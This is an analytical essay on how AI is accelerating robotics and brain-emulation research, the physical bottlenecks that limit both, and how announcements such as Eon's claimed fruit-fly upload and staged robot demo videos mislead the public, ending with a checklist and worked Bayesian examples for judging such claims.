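*SEAR* (2026) describes three ways to use a general AI model in robotics. The AI can write a program that the robot runs without the AI's help, which keeps the robot fast. It can stay in control and choose each command from live observations. Or it can do the research by collecting data, training a vision-language-action model, testing it and deciding what to try next. The field is moving quickly. *SEAR* came out in October and lists seven self-improving systems released since mid-September.

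The most striking result comes from *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which let a general AI model command robot arms directly, with no demonstrations or task-specific training. It succeeded 85.6% of the time on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 49.2% for a leading vision-language-action model. Giving the AI a memory of earlier attempts cut its failure rate on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks by a factor of 4.6.

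This is probably the best evidence so far that robots don't need new recordings for every new task. But it is a benchmark result, and a robot that fails one time in seven needs supervision. A robot that waits for a large model before each movement may also react too late when a glass starts to slip.

AI can also build the simulations in which robots practise. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, Astra built a simulation of the task that even included the sponge changing shape. It then wrote a control program and improved it in the simulation, and the program worked on the real robot. In one test the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over, so the researchers gave the AI a video of the failure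 and had it correct the simulation. Goldberg's doubts about simulating how robots handle objects will be much less convincing if AI can routinely make such corrections.

Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's company, has used the method to update about 30% of its American robots. In tests, each robot sorted the equivalent of over 15,000 extra parcels a year. That is a gain of well under 1%, since Ambi's earlier totals work out to about 4.5 million parcels per robot a year.

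Experiments on real robots are harder to speed up. Each trial involves running the robot, checking the result and putting everything back, and *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) points out that automating this is a substantial part of the work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues automated most of it. People first helped AI coding agents set up each task with safety limits, an automatic reset and a program that recognises success. The agents then read research papers, rewrote the training code and ran experiments by themselves. They reached 99% success at tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie.

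The 99% figure allows for eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight attempts. (They weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its previous failure, so the score partly measures recovery.)

Physical testing also limited how fast the agents could work. All three agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and motion are less predictable. Using eight robots instead of one only cut the time for this task from about five hours to two. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a similar system that could run unattended, but in the one case measured, it did not choose better versions of a robot's software than a person did.

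Even so, robots may soon learn a new narrow skill in a few hours of unattended practice, instead of needing weeks of an engineer's time. That would make them useful in many more workplaces, including small ones that can't afford a long setup.

### Hands, factories and safety trials

AI can design a robot hand and test it in simulation, but someone still has to build the hand and run it until it wears out. This could be fairly quick. At the pace of Figure's first job at BMW, a hand would close about a million times in five years. A test rig that closed it every five seconds would reach a million in 58 days. If each new version took a month to make, engineers could test about four generations a year, with many designs in each. Better design tools could help improve the hand, which has improved more slowly than any other part of the robot.

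Mass production would take longer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West, though converting a car plant can take under a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a common type. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

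If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. By comparison, 38,000 robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Denain and Rivière estimate what factories could produce if the robots were good enough, but they don't predict that the robots will be.

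Safety trials also take time that thinking can't replace. To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company needs about three million hours of operation without such an injury. A thousand robots would take a year if each worked 3,000 hours. Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would take less than three weeks, but such a short trial would miss the dangers that appear as robots wear out. AI can help by finding likely accidents in simulation first, but a regulator will probably still want the hours of real operation.

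### Could robots build more robots?

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots. Other researchers at Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, made this possibility central to their 2025 argument. They expect AI to start by making human workers more productive through better direction. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making robots and factories, and the system could double about once a year using existing physical technology. Much later, they think, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

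Future humanoid production depends heavily on the doubling time. If makers were producing three million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubled every year, they would be making 192 million a year by the end of 2036. Denain and Rivière find that output across all kinds of robot now doubles about every three years on average. At that rate, humanoid production would reach only 12 million a year by the end of 2036.

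Kapoor and colleagues reply to such arguments that the pace of change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on AI's abilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns. Robots that work beside people seem likely to face similar delays. Each workplace has to rearrange its jobs, train staff and settle who is liable for accidents, and the first safety standard for balancing robots is on a three-year timetable.

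Organisations can move much faster under pressure, however. US fighter-plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, according to Denain and Rivière. But even with wartime urgency and government money, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such obstacles as permanent either, and want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster. The same question applies to robot safety trials.

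Forethought's scenario is possible, but doubling every year requires robots that can do nearly all the work in mines and gear factories and on building sites. The scenario therefore describes what might happen after humanoid robots become generally capable, and gives little reason to expect that sooner. The reply from Kapoor and colleagues is more convincing for homes and hospitals than for fenced-off factories, where one owner can reorganise everything.

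### How long would an emulation take after human-level AI?

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how quickly a human emulation could follow once AI matches human researchers. Its author assumes that AI makes tracing neurons and designing experiments almost free, and that someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. That would still leave three stages of physical work, which mostly have to happen in order.

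| Stage | What takes the time | Fastest | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and learn | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature | 3 months | 12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then compare it with real behaviour | Correcting each mistake takes weeks to months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Prepare and scan a human brain | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks | 2 months | 4 months |
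| Total | | 7 months | 20 months |

The memo rounds the fastest total to about six months and says the process could easily take more than a year. Elsewhere it gives "several years" as the likely gap, so its author seems unsure of the timing.

In the first stage, researchers would stimulate lab-grown neurons, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine their chemistry to see what had changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. No one knows how many measurements researchers would need. Simulating the molecules in a computer would avoid growing the cells, but each simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI could lower that cost with better algorithms. The fastest schedule includes only two batches of real neurons and depends on the simulations mostly working.

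The least convincing assumption is that the mouse emulation will work after one or two attempts. Suppose the first set of neuron rules takes six months, each mouse test takes three, each failure requires another three-month batch of neurons, and the human scan takes three. With $n$ mouse tests, the total in months is

$$T = 6 + 3n + 3(n-1) + 3 = 6n + 6$$

If emulating a mouse takes one test, the estimate is a year. It rises to 18 months for two tests and three years for five. Nobody has validated an emulation of even a worm, so succeeding with a mouse in five tests would be remarkably good. Strong AI could find many mistakes in existing data before anyone scanned another mouse, but it can't find a missing molecule that nobody has measured.

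Learning is especially slow to test. The memo estimates that a human emulation could run at up to about five times normal speed. Checking that its personality stayed stable over one simulated year would therefore take at least ten weeks, and a fault that appeared late would mean starting again. The memo also suggests that a cautious team might test monkeys before scanning a person.

The human scan could also take longer than the table suggests. Finishing in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes of a design nobody has built yet. Manufacturers could start on them during the earlier stages but wouldn't yet know exactly what the microscopes had to detect. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. At about five labels per pass, 200 labels would mean scanning the brain 40 times, which would raise the work from 16,000 to 640,000 microscope-years.

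X-ray scanning might be faster. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* includes Logan Collins's estimate that powerful X-ray facilities could scan a human brain in about a year and a mouse brain in a few hours. The memo's estimate for one X-ray method is millions of years. The two estimates are probably based on very different techniques or levels of detail. Even if Collins is right, faster scanning wouldn't make neurons mature sooner or shorten a test of learning.

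Schons is more cautious than the memo. He expects AI to bring extraordinary gains in some places, but doubts that they will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast much of the work can go, and laboratory skills take years to learn. He also mentions the cost of equipment and the ethics of using human brain tissue. Capable robots could reduce the shortage of skilled laboratory workers, so progress in robotics might help brain research. But Schons's main point holds, because speeding up 20 of 30 steps leaves the other ten as slow as before.

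The memo's schedule describes a fast, well-funded project with few failures, so a year is closer to a minimum than a forecast. A near-term human emulation would also require human-level AI well before 2036. The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Together, these estimates leave a small chance of a human emulation by the end of 2036, if someone is willing to pay for it.

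### Would anyone still pay for an emulation?

Strong AI would remove one of the main commercial reasons to emulate people: getting human-quality thinking from a computer. The memo estimates that running a human emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, based on 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each. Even at five times normal speed, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the $200 that a senior professional might charge. An AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. For an emulation running at that speed to match the professional's price, GPUs would have to cost five cents an hour, and cheaper GPUs would make AI cheaper too.

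Some people have hoped that emulations would make advanced AI safer, because emulations would start with human values. Schons began his research with a similar hope, but is less sure of it now that AI is developing so quickly. According to the memo, an emulation probably wouldn't be more trustworthy than an AI system, since small errors in how its neurons learn could leave it "effectively drunk or insane". By the memo's calculation, an extra $100 million spent on emulation before human-level AI would bring the first human emulation forward by only about a week. If funders accept this reasoning, they may put off paying for the slow laboratory work, and emulation could arrive later than Schons expects.

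Medical and scientific motives should last longer. Schons hopes researchers could run some mental health experiments on an emulation before trying them on living subjects, and use brain models to study how firing neurons produce personality and consciousness. AI might find new treatments without emulating a brain, but it couldn't learn everything about a real brain without detailed measurements of one. Governments might therefore keep paying for brain maps and animal models even if they saw no reason to emulate a whole person.

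AI doesn't weaken the motive of people who want to survive as uploads, but few could afford to keep an upload running. At $40,000 an hour, running one person continuously would cost about $350 million a year, and nearly $9 million even if the price fell fortyfold. In the McGovern Institute's article, Brown, the MIT doctoral student, also fears that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or control of their lives to build a digital model that isn't really them.

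Cheap AI would probably increase demand for robots. Software can't carry boxes or clean a bathroom, so physical work would remain scarce even as mental work became cheap. Denain and Rivière expect almost unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker at a fraction of the cost.

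## How do announcements, journalism and forums distort expectations?

Many people form their expectations of robots and uploading from short videos and headlines. In early March 2026, a video of a virtual fly drew millions of views. The fly walked around a sandpit, cleaned itself and ate banana beside a flickering picture of a brain. Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to upload people one day, made the video. Eon had built something interesting but had not uploaded a fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, nevertheless posted *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) on 8 March, calling the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

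### What controlled the virtual fly?

Two days later the company explained its method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats four steps:

1. Something happens to the virtual body. A leg touches sugar, for example, or dust collects on an antenna, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in a brain model.
2. The brain model, which is mainly the 2024 feeding model by Shiu and colleagues, runs for 15 milliseconds.
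3. The program reads a few output neurons that Eon picked by hand. Two types set the direction, another sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the virtual body turn these commands into movements of its 87 joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

This happens about 67 times a second. The controllers could already make the virtual fly body walk and groom, because they came with that body, which other researchers had built. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body, and about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn them into leg movements. Eon used only a few of the neurons that carry commands and none of those in the nerve cord.

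The brain model was therefore choosing from a few ready-made actions. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body hides the brain model's mistakes, because the walking controller produces a neat step even when the brain model's signal is badly timed. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also points out that the lit-up brain activity in the video came from a separate model of the visual system. Eon itself called that model's contribution "somewhat decorative", because it had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

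The 91% figure almost certainly comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, which tested a brain model without a body, so it doesn't measure how the virtual fly behaved. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross gave 95% for the same model in an announcement that Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The 95% figure matches the result of the paper's largest experiment, in which guessing "no effect" every time would also have scored well. In December, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) still described a virtual body that could "walk and groom at 91% behavior accuracy".

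In its technical post, Eon acknowledged most of the limitations. The model had almost no learning, hunger or hormones, and Eon had chosen the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily. The company also warned against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. Andregg's announcement also included caveats, such as that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. Joining the parts in a loop was useful engineering, because the model's outputs could now affect its next inputs. Few scientists would have objected if Eon had described it that way from the start, but the news would have reached hardly anyone else.

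### Can an upload be partial?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had privately told the company not to claim a fly upload without "damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The economist Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment, which suggests but doesn't prove that he agreed. In a longer statement, Hayworth accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who will eventually upload a fly. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap and also advises Eon, was more positive and looked forward to learning what worked and what didn't.

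Andregg stood by the claim. He told The Verge, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that uploading is not "a binary concept" and has "different levels". He compared the fly to a start-up's first basic product. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the lead author of the 2024 model, was more cautious. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, he agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

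Andregg is right that a model can be more or less faithful, but "we've uploaded a fruit fly" doesn't specify how faithful this one is, and most people will assume the highest level. If a simplified brain model counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's model was one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. The virtual fly also isn't a copy of any individual, because Eon combined one animal's wiring with a visual model and a body from other sources. Nobody checked whether it had any habit or memory of the fly whose brain was mapped.

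The word affects what people expect next. Researchers still have to find out how to emulate a fly accurately, but someone who believes that the fly is finished may expect a mouse to be the same job with 500 times as many neurons. The Verge reports that Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, well ahead of even Schons's forecast.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington replied with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a virtual fly body to a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. The body sent sensory signals to the worm model, and a separate neural network translated the activity of the model's motor neurons into leg movements. The researchers kept the worm model's connections fixed and trained the separate network by reinforcement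 learning until the body walked like a real fly.

It walked convincingly. Realistic movement is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is right if a trainable network connects the model to the body. The experiment doesn't exactly reproduce Eon's work, though. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes hand-chosen links and existing controllers that imitate real flies. Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell which account is right, but under either one, the virtual fly could have walked without a realistic brain.

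The journal eLife published the experiment with three reviews, which supported the warning but found gaps in the evidence. Brunton's team had written that a randomly connected network could do the worm's job equally well, but they hadn't tried one. One reviewer asked them to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version or some other simple system. Without that comparison, the team couldn't rule out that the worm's wiring had helped, since worms crawl in rhythmic waves and walking needs a rhythm too. Another reviewer asked how the team would have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. This is the most difficult question for the field, because a researcher who puts a fly's brain in a fly's body wouldn't know in advance whether the model was meaningful.

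Some researchers do include random networks for comparison. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a trained controller with the layout of a fly's brain. Its sensory, central and motor neurons developed clearly different patterns of activity, while those in a random network behaved nearly alike. But the random network matched only the total numbers of neurons and connections. That makes it fairly easy to beat, because real brains also have a few neurons with far more connections than the rest.

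Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, used much stricter comparisons and no trained parts. They simulated the leg circuits from two fly maps, along with rewired versions that kept more and more of the original structure. In the first map, 19 of 40 rewired networks could produce a stronger rhythm than the real wiring. The researchers also measured whether opposing muscles took turns, as they must when a leg bends and straightens. For 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, the score was

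$$S = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{p=1}^{20} G_p\,\rho(e_p, f_p)$$

where $\rho(e_p, f_p)$ is the correlation between the signals to the two groups in pair $p$, and $G_p$ is 0 if either signal barely changes and 1 otherwise. Perfect alternation in every pair would score 1. The real wiring scored 0.31, and no rewired network scored above 0.15. In the second map, the scores were 0.17 and at most 0.08. Moving about a quarter of the inputs from one muscle group to its opposite destroyed the coordination, although the rhythm continued.

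So proper leg coordination in a model is much better evidence that the wiring matters than twitching, which is poor evidence. The real scores were far from 1, so in these simple models the wiring explains only part of how a fly walks. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the sphinx that wiring maps are useless.

### How the claim fared on X, in the press and on forums

On X, Elon Musk replied "wow" and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly a living being online. Andregg's caveats were in the same thread as his claim, and Hayworth's objection was on the same site, but a person who saw only the video and the first line would have missed them. A correction was also easy to miss under Wissner-Gross's post in his newsletter, The Innermost Loop, which said the video was "not an animation". Among the congratulations, one reader explained that the brain model was only steering, and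 that separate software produced the leg movements.

Some news sites repeated the claim as fact. Barrientos, in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, wrote that the virtual fly walked and groomed "exactly like its biological counterpart". Futurism's headline, *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, also presented the claim as fact, although the article began by attributing it to the company. The economics blog Marginal Revolution titled its post *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) but noted that the work was unpublished. The Decoder attributed the claim in its headline, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

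The Verge and The Transmitter did better because they asked scientists who didn't work for Eon. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that Eon's technical post still didn't explain the 91%. He wanted the company to compare the fly with data from real animals, using clearly defined measures.

Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quickly found the main technical weakness. They asked whether the program was just playing a walking animation whenever certain neurons fired, and compared the brain's control to the arrow keys in a game. One commenter, who had done a doctorate in a laboratory that studies how flies move, explained which parts came from earlier research. But the discussion also turned to motives, and one commenter dismissed Hayworth's statement as petty.

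LessWrong, a forum for people interested in AI and reasoning, had the most detailed argument. Aurelia Song, who helped found Eon and advises it, called the fly a "partial upload" there. Song argued that a wiring map with very simple neurons might have produced nothing like an animal's behaviour, so its success is weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. That is a reasonable point about Shiu's 2024 results, but the video adds little to it because the movements were already built into the body. Another member examined Eon's statements and concluded that most weren't plainly false, but that together they were misleading.

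These few articles and discussions can't show which medium is generally most accurate. In this case, accuracy seems to have depended most on whether someone with relevant knowledge and no stake in Eon took part. The most useful forum discussions also had the advantage of coming after the technical post, while many news stories were based on the video.

A second wave followed in September, after researchers released the male fly's wiring map. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that software engineers had immediately used the map to run the video game Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several such projects and found that most didn't use the brain to connect the senses to movement. The fly that appeared to play the music game Beat Saber had learned a single track and barely used its vision. In other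 projects, so much of the training happened outside the wiring that the map hardly mattered. Mineault, a neuroscientist, was still pleased to see the public playing with real scientific data, and a joke about a fly playing Doom does do much less harm than a company's claim to have uploaded an animal.

### How much does science news exaggerate?

The best measurements of exaggeration come from health research. Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases from British universities with the scientific papers they described and with 668 news stories. Their 2014 study in the BMJ, a medical journal, found that news stories exaggerated mostly when the press release already had.

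| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the press release contained it | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers went beyond the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation became a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A result in animals became a result in people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures give a rough idea of where exaggeration starts. If a share $q$ of press releases exaggerate, and the news exaggerates in a share $a$ of stories based on those releases and a share $b$ of the others, then the share of exaggerated stories that followed an exaggerated release is

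$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

If exaggerated press releases receive as much coverage as other releases, they account for about 69% of news stories with exaggerated advice, 69% of those with exaggerated causal claims, and 83% of those that exaggerate what animal research shows about humans. Sumner's group found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since press officers and journalists may be equally tempted to exaggerate some findings.

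In a 2019 randomised trial, Rachel Adams and colleagues edited some of 312 health press releases so that the wording matched the strength of the evidence. The resulting headlines were accurate 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the other group. Many press offices had changed the wording again before publication. Among releases that went out with accurate wording, 60% of news headlines were accurate, against 32% for the rest. That comparison is less reliable, because the releases with accurate wording were no longer a random selection. Coverage didn't fall in either case, so universities seem to lose little by wording releases accurately.

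A start-up needs investors as well as press coverage. It may also announce a result without a scientific paper, as Eon did, which leaves reporters nothing to check the announcement against. Social media can then distort expectations further. Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues (2018) studied about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter, now X, and found that people were 70% more likely to repost false ones than true ones. The study included only stories that fact-checkers had judged, many of them about politics, so the figure may not apply to stories about robots or brains.

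### What robot videos leave out

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots danced, served drinks and chatted with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Musk predicted that Optimus would eventually babysit children and mow lawns, but he didn't tell the audience that people were remotely controlling much of what the robots did. Some guests found out when they asked a robot and were told that a human was helping, and news reports confirmed it within days. The robots reportedly walked using their own software, so the event was some evidence of progress in walking, but almost none that Optimus could serve a drink by itself.

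The guests made a natural mistake. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), Brooks argues that a robot's appearance leads people to expect a certain level of intelligence and ability. A person who can pour a drink and make conversation can almost certainly wipe the bar too. People apply the same reasoning to a robot with a head and two hands, though it may have learned only one of these tasks, or none.

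Nine months earlier, Musk had posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a person's hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then added that Optimus couldn't yet do this by itself, but said it would one day do so anywhere, without needing a fixed table and a box containing a single shirt. The video had made it easy to miss that a person was controlling the robot remotely and that the setup had been simplified.

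Speeding up a video can be just as misleading, even when the video is labelled as sped up. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a video of a robot folding towels, clearly labelled as running at 50 times normal speed. The robot folded all 50 towels in their tests, but each took nearly 25 minutes. In the video, each towel takes about 30 seconds, roughly the time a person might need.

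Selection is harder to spot, because a company can film many attempts and publish the best. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ and the company films $n$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one good clip is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one good clip in ten attempts. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time is practically certain to produce one. If someone thinks a robot is equally likely to be either of these, a clip that the company chose from ten attempts should raise the probability that it is the more reliable one only from 50% to 53%. A success in a single attempt announced in advance would raise it to 83%.

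Some researchers have tried to correct the impression themselves. In January 2024, clips of Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot from Stanford, spread widely online. They showed it cooking and cleaning, partly by itself and partly under remote control. Its builders, including Tony Zhao, who now runs Sunday Robotics, then published a collection of its failures. This probably did the project little harm, and it gave viewers a much better idea of what the robot could do.

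Headlines about business deals often inflate their scale. China Daily reported a "large-scale deployment" that was a six-day trial of eight robots. In early 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" of robots at BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune that only one was working at a time. Figure disputed Fortune's report. In December 2025, 1X announced plans to supply up to 10,000 robots by 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, but each company would still have to decide whether it wanted any.

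Even when a video is accurate, a useful product may be many years away. Brooks's rule of thumb, drawn from his own career, is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time at low cost. Each further nine, such as reaching 99.99%, takes about another ten years. Better AI could shorten the wait, but laundry folding has fit the rule so far. Sixteen years after the Berkeley video, Sunday Robotics reported folding 99.1% of garments successfully, still short of 99.9%.

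### How sceptics get it wrong

Sceptics also make mistakes, and these are easier to overlook because caution sounds responsible. One is to dismiss a result because it isn't the final goal. Bates's complaint that "the fly does not fly" was a good reply to the word "uploaded", but it would be a poor way to judge the research behind the video, because a model that can't fly could still reproduce feeding accurately. A result is better judged against what researchers could do a few years earlier, and by that standard the fly models of 2024 were a real advance.

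Critics can also get the facts wrong. Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon's model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. The model does include both, but only as crude estimates based on predicted neurotransmitters and the number of synapses.

Sceptics occasionally dismiss a real robot as fake. In November 2025 UBTECH published a video of hundreds of its humanoids standing in rows in a warehouse. Adcock, whose company competes with UBTECH, said that all but the one in front were fake. UBTECH denied it and released more footage. Its later sales suggest that it could make that many. The same month, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented a humanoid that walked so naturally that many people thought there was someone inside. Staff cut open the covering on its leg to show the machinery.

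Another mistake is to change the definition of success after a robot has met it. Nikolai Ensslen came close to this when he replied to Figure's tests that a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time. A harder standard can be fair, though. When robots had done most of Holson's first fifteen chores, he set fifteen harder ones, but he also awarded the medals for the first round and published the new tasks before anyone attempted them. A critic who does neither can always say that nothing has been achieved. Enthusiasts change definitions too, as Andregg did when he defended an upload as one level among several.

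Videos of robots failing spectacularly can be as misleading as polished demonstrations. In June 2015, clips of robots falling over while opening doors, climbing stairs and getting out of cars became very popular. They came from the finals of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The clips fairly showed how two-legged robots performed at the time, but not what was possible, since eleven years later a humanoid ran a half-marathon faster than any person has.

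Bankruptcies are weaker evidence than they look, because most start-ups fail even in industries that succeed. Suppose 70% of humanoid companies would fail if the technology were going to work within ten years, and 90% if it weren't. For someone who began at 50%, one bankruptcy should lower the probability that it will work only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 44\%$$

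The percentages are invented, but one failure is weak evidence unless failure is rare in industries that succeed. Ten failures would be much stronger evidence if they were independent, but a single slump in funding can close many companies at once. The reason for a bankruptcy is usually more informative than the bankruptcy itself. Customers returning robots because they needed constant help would be a bad sign for the whole industry. But iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after selling tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners. It had lost ground to cheaper rivals whose robots did the same job.

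Past disappointment is also a poor reason to write off a whole approach. In his talk, Brooks lists the AI hype cycles he knows of, including six waves of neural networks since 1943. He uses the list to warn against excitement, but the sixth wave is generative AI, which includes today's chatbots. Humanoid robots appear twice, from 1992 to 2018 and again from 2024.

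## How can a reader test a claim that either is close?

A reader could have found most of what was wrong with Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly by asking what moved the virtual fly's legs. That question requires no training in neuroscience, and a few similar ones can test most claims about robots and brain emulation. The quickest questions come first, because a claim that fails one may not be worth checking further.

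1. Write down the exact milestone, with a place and a date. A commenter on Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* suggests separating a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and a rollout to other sites, because people call all of them "deployment".
2. Find out what did the work. It may have been the robot's own software, a remote person, or a controller that could already perform the movement. The result is evidence only about the parts that produced it.
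3. Ask how many attempts there were, how many failed, and what was new to the system. One success says little about reliability, and a robot that gets 95% of steps right still fails most 20-step jobs.
4. Ask whether the result would look the same with the supposedly important part replaced. A virtual fly walked convincingly with a worm's nervous system, so its walk was no evidence for the brain model.
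5. Find the slowest remaining step and how fast it is improving. Rapid progress on the other steps can't bring the finish forward past that one.
6. Check the claimant's earlier dates and what they gain from being believed. Tesla's date for selling Optimus slipped by 24 months in 30, which is a good reason to add time to the next one. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it does make independent evidence more valuable.
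7. Write down what would change your mind, and by when. People find it easy to reinterpret a vague prediction after the event, whichever side they were on.

### How little can a video prove?

Suppose a company claims that its robot can do most chores in any home, and you give the claim a 1% chance of being true. The company then releases an impressive video. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that such a video would appear. If it is false, there is still a 50% chance, because the company could use a remote operator or pick the best of many attempts. These percentages are invented, but they show how the reasoning works:

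$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{video}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 such claims, about 100 are true, and 90 of those come with a good video. Of the 9,900 false ones, 4,950 also come with a good video. A person who has seen only the video can't tell the 90 true claims from the 4,950 false ones.

Now suppose outsiders choose the chores and the homes, forbid remote help and count every failure. Suppose also that a robot that can do what is claimed passes this test 80% of the time, and one that can't passes 2% of the time. Then 72 of the 90 true claims pass, along with 99 of the 4,950 false ones. A pass therefore raises the probability that the claim is true from 1.8% to 42%, and a second pass in different homes, with different testers, would raise it to about 97%. Failing the first test would lower it to about 0.4%.

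The video raised the probability so little because it was nearly as likely to appear if the claim were false as if it were true. More videos help only if they are independent. Ten independent videos would raise the probability from 1% to 78%, but ten clips that one company chose from the same robot provide little more evidence than one.

A test can also bring people who start with different estimates closer together. An optimist who began at 20% would be at 31% after the video and 95% after one successful test. After two successful tests, the optimist and the sceptic would both be above 95%.

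### Brooks's four time scales

Many wrong dates come from measuring the speed of one kind of progress and applying it to another. Brooks separates four kinds:

| Kind of progress | How long it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| From a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | The first computational model of a neuron dates from 1943, and neural networks took over image labelling in 2012 |
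| Hype | No fixed length, but it can spread within months | San Francisco's buses carried no adverts for AI agents in mid-2025, and soon carried little else about AI |
| From a well-engineered product to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

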